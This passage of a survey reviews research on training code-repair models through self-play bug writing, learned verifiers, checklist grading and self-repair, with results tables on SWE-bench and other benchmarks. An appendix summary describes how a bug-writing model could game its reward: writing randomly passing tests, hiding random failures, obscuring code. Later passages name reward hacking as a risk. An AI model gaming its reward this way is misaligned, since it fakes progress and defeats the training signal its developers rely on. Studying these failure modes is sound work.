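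Wei and colleagues trained a version of Code World Model, Meta's 32-billion-parameter model, that had not yet had reinforcement learning. Its score rose by 10.4 points (52 more issues solved) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real, human-checked issues from Python projects, and by 7.8 points (57 more) on the 731 harder problems of SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers estimate a standard error of about 2 points for comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, so the gain there is unlikely to be due to chance.

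Self-play also stayed ahead of a version of the model trained on human-written issues and tests from the same projects. Both versions learned from test results, so the comparison isolates the source of the tasks. It doesn't show what SFT would have achieved, though an SFT control would have been easy to build because the original code is a known correct answer to every invented bug.

When Wei and colleagues simply asked the model for a bug, it tended to change a single value on one line, and training on those bugs helped least. Telling it to delete code worked better, and mixing deletions with changes from the project's history worked best. Rewarding the model for bugs of the right difficulty worked only slightly better than rewarding it for any valid bug.

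In an appendix, Wei and colleagues explain how a bug writer could defeat the training scheme. Its reward is highest when the fixer succeeds about a fifth of the time. It could reach that rate by writing a test that passes at random one time in five, whatever the fixer does. If the tests were kept unchanged, the bug writer could hide a random failure in the code and make the code too obscure to understand. It could also stick to one narrow kind of problem and make it harder as the fixer improved. These strategies are theoretical, and the researchers suggest limiting how far the bug writer moves from its original instructions. Choi and colleagues tried a stricter limit, letting the bug writer choose only from a list of valid small code changes. The average fix rate fell to 23.4 percent, below the untrained model's, so restricting the bugs isn't enough if the model learns the wrong things from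 the permitted ones.

### Training on a verifier's scores

BOOSTAPR shows most clearly what SFT, choosing among patches and reinforcement learning each add. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on repairs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keeping only those that passed the tests. The fine-tuned model then wrote four patches for each training bug. They trained a smaller model on these patches and their test results to predict how good a patch was. Finally, they trained the repair model with PPO, using the smaller model's predictions as the reward.

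| Version | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Defects4J (%) | HumanEval-Java (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8 | 11.3 | 64.0 |
| SFT | 23.4 | 14.9 | 73.1 |
| SFT, with the verifier choosing the patch | 26.1 | – | – |
| SFT, then PPO on the verifier's scores | 38.3 | 19.2 | 79.4 |
| The same, with a second verifier for edited lines | 40.7 | 24.8 | 84.5 |

On SWE-bench Verified, using the verifier to choose a patch raised the SFT model's score by 2.7 points, while training on the verifier's scores raised it by 14.9. A second verifier divides the reward among the edited lines. For a failed patch, it learns from the error trace which edits were on the path to the failure. This verifier added another 2.4 points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.2 to 3.6.

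Some of the gain on SWE-bench Verified may come from learning the output format. The model has to write patches in a strict format, and training penalised malformed patches, which count as failures. Learning this format can't explain the results on HumanEval-Java, where the model returns complete code and the full method beat SFT by 11.4 points.

BOOSTAPR has no control that continues SFT with the same amount of compute. SFT learned only from Claude's correct repairs, about 35 percent of Claude's attempts, while reinforcement learning could also learn from the model's own failures, for which the verifier had seen test results. The 17.3 points therefore measure the value of adding a second stage with new feedback, which is useful to a team with working tests, but they don't show that a model can supply that feedback itself.

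The verifier worked best when it was given only the patch. Also showing it the bug lowered the final score from 40.7 to 38.9 percent. Li and colleagues suspect that a verifier given the bug learns which bugs are easy. But without the bug, a verifier can't check whether the patch fixes it, and has to rely on what successful patches usually look like. The verifier's training target also rewarded short patches and patches that could be applied to the code, and it could partly recognise these from the text alone.

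Xu and colleagues came closer to self-judgement with R4P, a verifier that reads an issue and four candidate patches and judges which are correct. It does this without tests or the developer's fix, but it was trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches, which were labelled using tests. Comparing patches helps it find mistakes, since one patch may handle a case that another overlooks. The table shows accuracy on 1,340 patches by other coding systems, about half of them correct. The last column applies the earlier formula for preference pairs, assuming each judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong patches.

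| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Correctly ordered pairs per reversed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, before verifier training | 61.9 | 2.6 |
| R4P, the same model after training | 72.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 76.2 | 10 |

Xu and colleagues then used R4P's verdicts as the only reward for training another model, Qwen3-32B, which searched and edited projects but never ran code. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 16.2 to 26.2 percent within 300 training steps, with no sign of reward hacking in that time. Training on verdicts reached by reading code can therefore improve repair even when more than a quarter of those verdicts are wrong.

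This is encouraging for self-reward training, but the verifier had learned from thousands of test results, and the policy was a different model. Xu and colleagues didn't train the policy on verdicts from the judge that scored 61.9 percent, which would be closer to what a model of this size could produce without help. GPT-5 was more accurate than R4P without special training, so a stronger policy might need less training to judge patches, though its own patches would probably also be harder to judge.

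### Why a good selector can be a bad teacher

Choosing among several patches at run time leaves the repair model unchanged and requires extra attempts on every bug. Training changes the model, so even its first attempt can improve. Shum and colleagues found that a verifier that is good at choosing patches isn't necessarily a good training reward. They compared two verifiers that gave gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points when used to choose patches. When used as training rewards, one led to steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

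An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one of four patches is correct, and two verifiers score them as follows:

| Patch | Verifier A's score | GRPO advantage | Verifier B's score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | +1.72 | 0.90 | +0.63 |
| Wrong | 0.20 | −0.47 | 0.88 | +0.57 |
| Wrong | 0.20 | −0.47 | 0.87 | +0.54 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | −0.78 | 0.10 | −1.73 |

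Both verifiers choose the correct patch. But training on B's scores makes two wrong patches more likely, by almost as much as the correct one, because GRPO uses every score in the group. Shum and colleagues therefore also measure how often a verifier scores a successful attempt above a failed one, across all attempts, and whether its scores match the real chance of success. The verifier that caused the collapse was worse on both measures.

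The final verifier, SWE-RM, was trained on attempts labelled by tests. With fewer than 5,000 training examples, choosing from more candidates could lower the success rate.

In reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues added SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, to a reward based on tests. A successful attempt gets 1 plus the score, and an attempt that finishes but fails gets only the score. The verifier can therefore rank successes against each other and failures against each other, but it can't rank a failure above a success. This combination reached 54.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8 for tests alone. On four other benchmarks, SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone, and the combination did better than either. With a poorly calibrated verifier, the result on SWE-Bench Live was 12.0 percent, compared with 20.0 for tests alone.

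The next table lists the two uses of each verifier on SWE-bench Verified separately. The models and starting scores differ, so the rows don't rank the verifiers.

| Verifier | Gain from choosing among patches | Gain from training on its scores |
|---|---|---|
| BOOSTAPR's first verifier | 2.7 points over SFT | 14.9 points over SFT |
| R4P | 6.6 points, from 16 patches, after training | 10.0 points over the starting model |
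| SWE-RM | 10.4 and 7.6 points for two models, from 32 attempts | 3.0 points over training on tests alone |
| Agentic Rubrics | 14.6 points over a random choice, from 16 patches | Not tested |

### What a model can do with its own checklist

Agentic Rubrics had the largest gain from choosing, and its ablations show how much of this depends on a strong outside model. Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each project and write a checklist for a good repair, without seeing the hidden tests or the developer's fix. GPT-5 then marked each item as met or not. The score is

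S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where sᵢ is 1 if the patch meets item i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the item's importance from 1 to 3. The patch with the highest score wins.

The researchers compared several ways of choosing from 16 patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B:

| How the system chose | Issues solved (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 39.6 |
| Checklist by Qwen3-Coder itself, graded by GPT-5 | About 45 |
| The patch most similar to the others | 47.6 |
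| Tests by Claude | 49.0 |
| GPT-5's direct verdict | 50.2 |
| Checklist by Claude, graded by GPT-5 | 54.2 |
| With the hidden tests, the best possible choice | 65.6 |

Qwen3-Coder gained only about a third as much from its own checklists as from Claude's, and GPT-5 still did the grading. Choosing the patch whose text most resembled the other 15 worked better, raising the success rate by 8 points without a judge. The model's samples therefore contained some information about which patches were correct. However, this result applies only to choosing among patches. Training on agreement can make the model's common mistakes more common, as the experiments with majority voting found.

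Checklists can also find faults that tests miss, though not reliably. When a patch passed the hidden tests but got a low checklist score, GPT-5 judged 54 percent of the objections useful, such as those pointing out a missed edge case. The other 46 percent included demands that the fix be written in one particular way. A model trained on these scores might learn to satisfy both kinds of objection. Raghavendra and colleagues left training for later work and named reward hacking as one of the difficulties.

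### Repairing students' programs

Koutcheme and colleagues compared training a model on its own attempts with SFT on a stronger model's answers, but mainly measured how well the models explained bugs. They trained two models of about 3 billion parameters each on 690 faulty Python programs from introductory courses. When the models trained on their own attempts, using a relative of GRPO, a repair scored 1 if it passed every test, 0.5 if it passed more tests than the student's program, and −1 if it didn't compile. A fully correct repair also earned up to 1 point for staying close to the text of the student's program, because a student learns more from a small correction than from a new program.

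For SFT, GPT-4o-mini wrote reasoning and repairs for the same faulty programs. Two language models then judged the explanations, corrections and hints that the trained models produced, and a feature counted only if both judges accepted it. The table gives the percentage accepted after two passes through the training data for the reward-trained models.

| Model and measure | Start | SFT on GPT-4o-mini's repairs | Rewards for own repairs |
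|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, accurate explanation | 49.6 | 59.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen, accurate correction | 39.1 | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Llama, accurate explanation | 37.4 | 42.9 | 43.5 |
| Llama, accurate correction | 34.5 | 42.9 | 40.5 |
| Llama, correct hint | 67.5 | 52.7 | 72.6 |

The two methods were about equally good, except on Llama's hints, which SFT made worse. A small model can apparently learn as much from testing its own repairs as from copying a stronger model's. However, GPT-4o-mini was also one of the two judges, and it may have favoured the models trained on its text. The judges were fallible in other ways too, and no teachers or students checked the results. Better explanations also don't necessarily mean that the models repaired more programs.

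For Llama, SFT followed by rewards worked best on explanations and corrections. It raised the share of accurate explanations to 59.4 percent and of accurate corrections to 56.3 percent, but the model's hints stayed well below the starting model's. For Qwen, combining the two methods added little.

### Asking a model to repair its own code

In self-repair at run time, an older method related to self-reward training, the model writes a program, receives feedback on it and tries again, but its parameters don't change. Olausson, Inala and colleagues found in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) that the model's feedback on its own code could be the bottleneck. If the model can't explain what is wrong, it has little to guide its second attempt.

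More recent results suggest that finding the fault by reading remained difficult, at least for models from 2025. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the faulty programs from their benchmark, with and without the output of the failed tests:

| Task for GPT-5.2 | Without test output (%) | With test output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the human bugs | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| Repair Qwen 7B's mistakes | 19.7 | 44.9 |
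| Repair gpt-oss-20b's mistakes | 17.3 | 50.4 |
| Write the program from scratch | 46.5 | – |

GPT-5.2 solved nearly half of the tasks from scratch, but repaired fewer than a fifth of the two models' mistakes when it read the code without test output. The faulty program seems to have misled it. Test output removed most or all of this disadvantage, partly because it can reveal requirements missing from the task description. Claude Sonnet and o4-mini showed the same pattern on the two models' mistakes. Test output made no difference to the score on the planted human bugs, which were small faults in otherwise correct programs. The stronger models of late 2026 may depend less on test output.

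A second attempt can also help just because it is another attempt. Choi and colleagues had two larger models write programs, and then passed the programs to a 7-billion-parameter fixer for one round of repair. Drawing two fresh programs from the larger model is a useful comparison, since it also takes two attempts:

| Model that wrote the program | One attempt (%) | Two fresh attempts (%) | One attempt, then the untrained fixer (%) | One attempt, then the anchored self-play fixer (%) |
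|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 29.5 | 37.0 | 35.4 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 30.3 | 37.0 | 33.1 | 38.6 |

The trained fixer did about as well as a second fresh attempt, slightly worse for one model and slightly better for the other. It is also much smaller, so its attempt takes less compute. A fresh attempt by the larger model was a better choice than the untrained fixer for both models.
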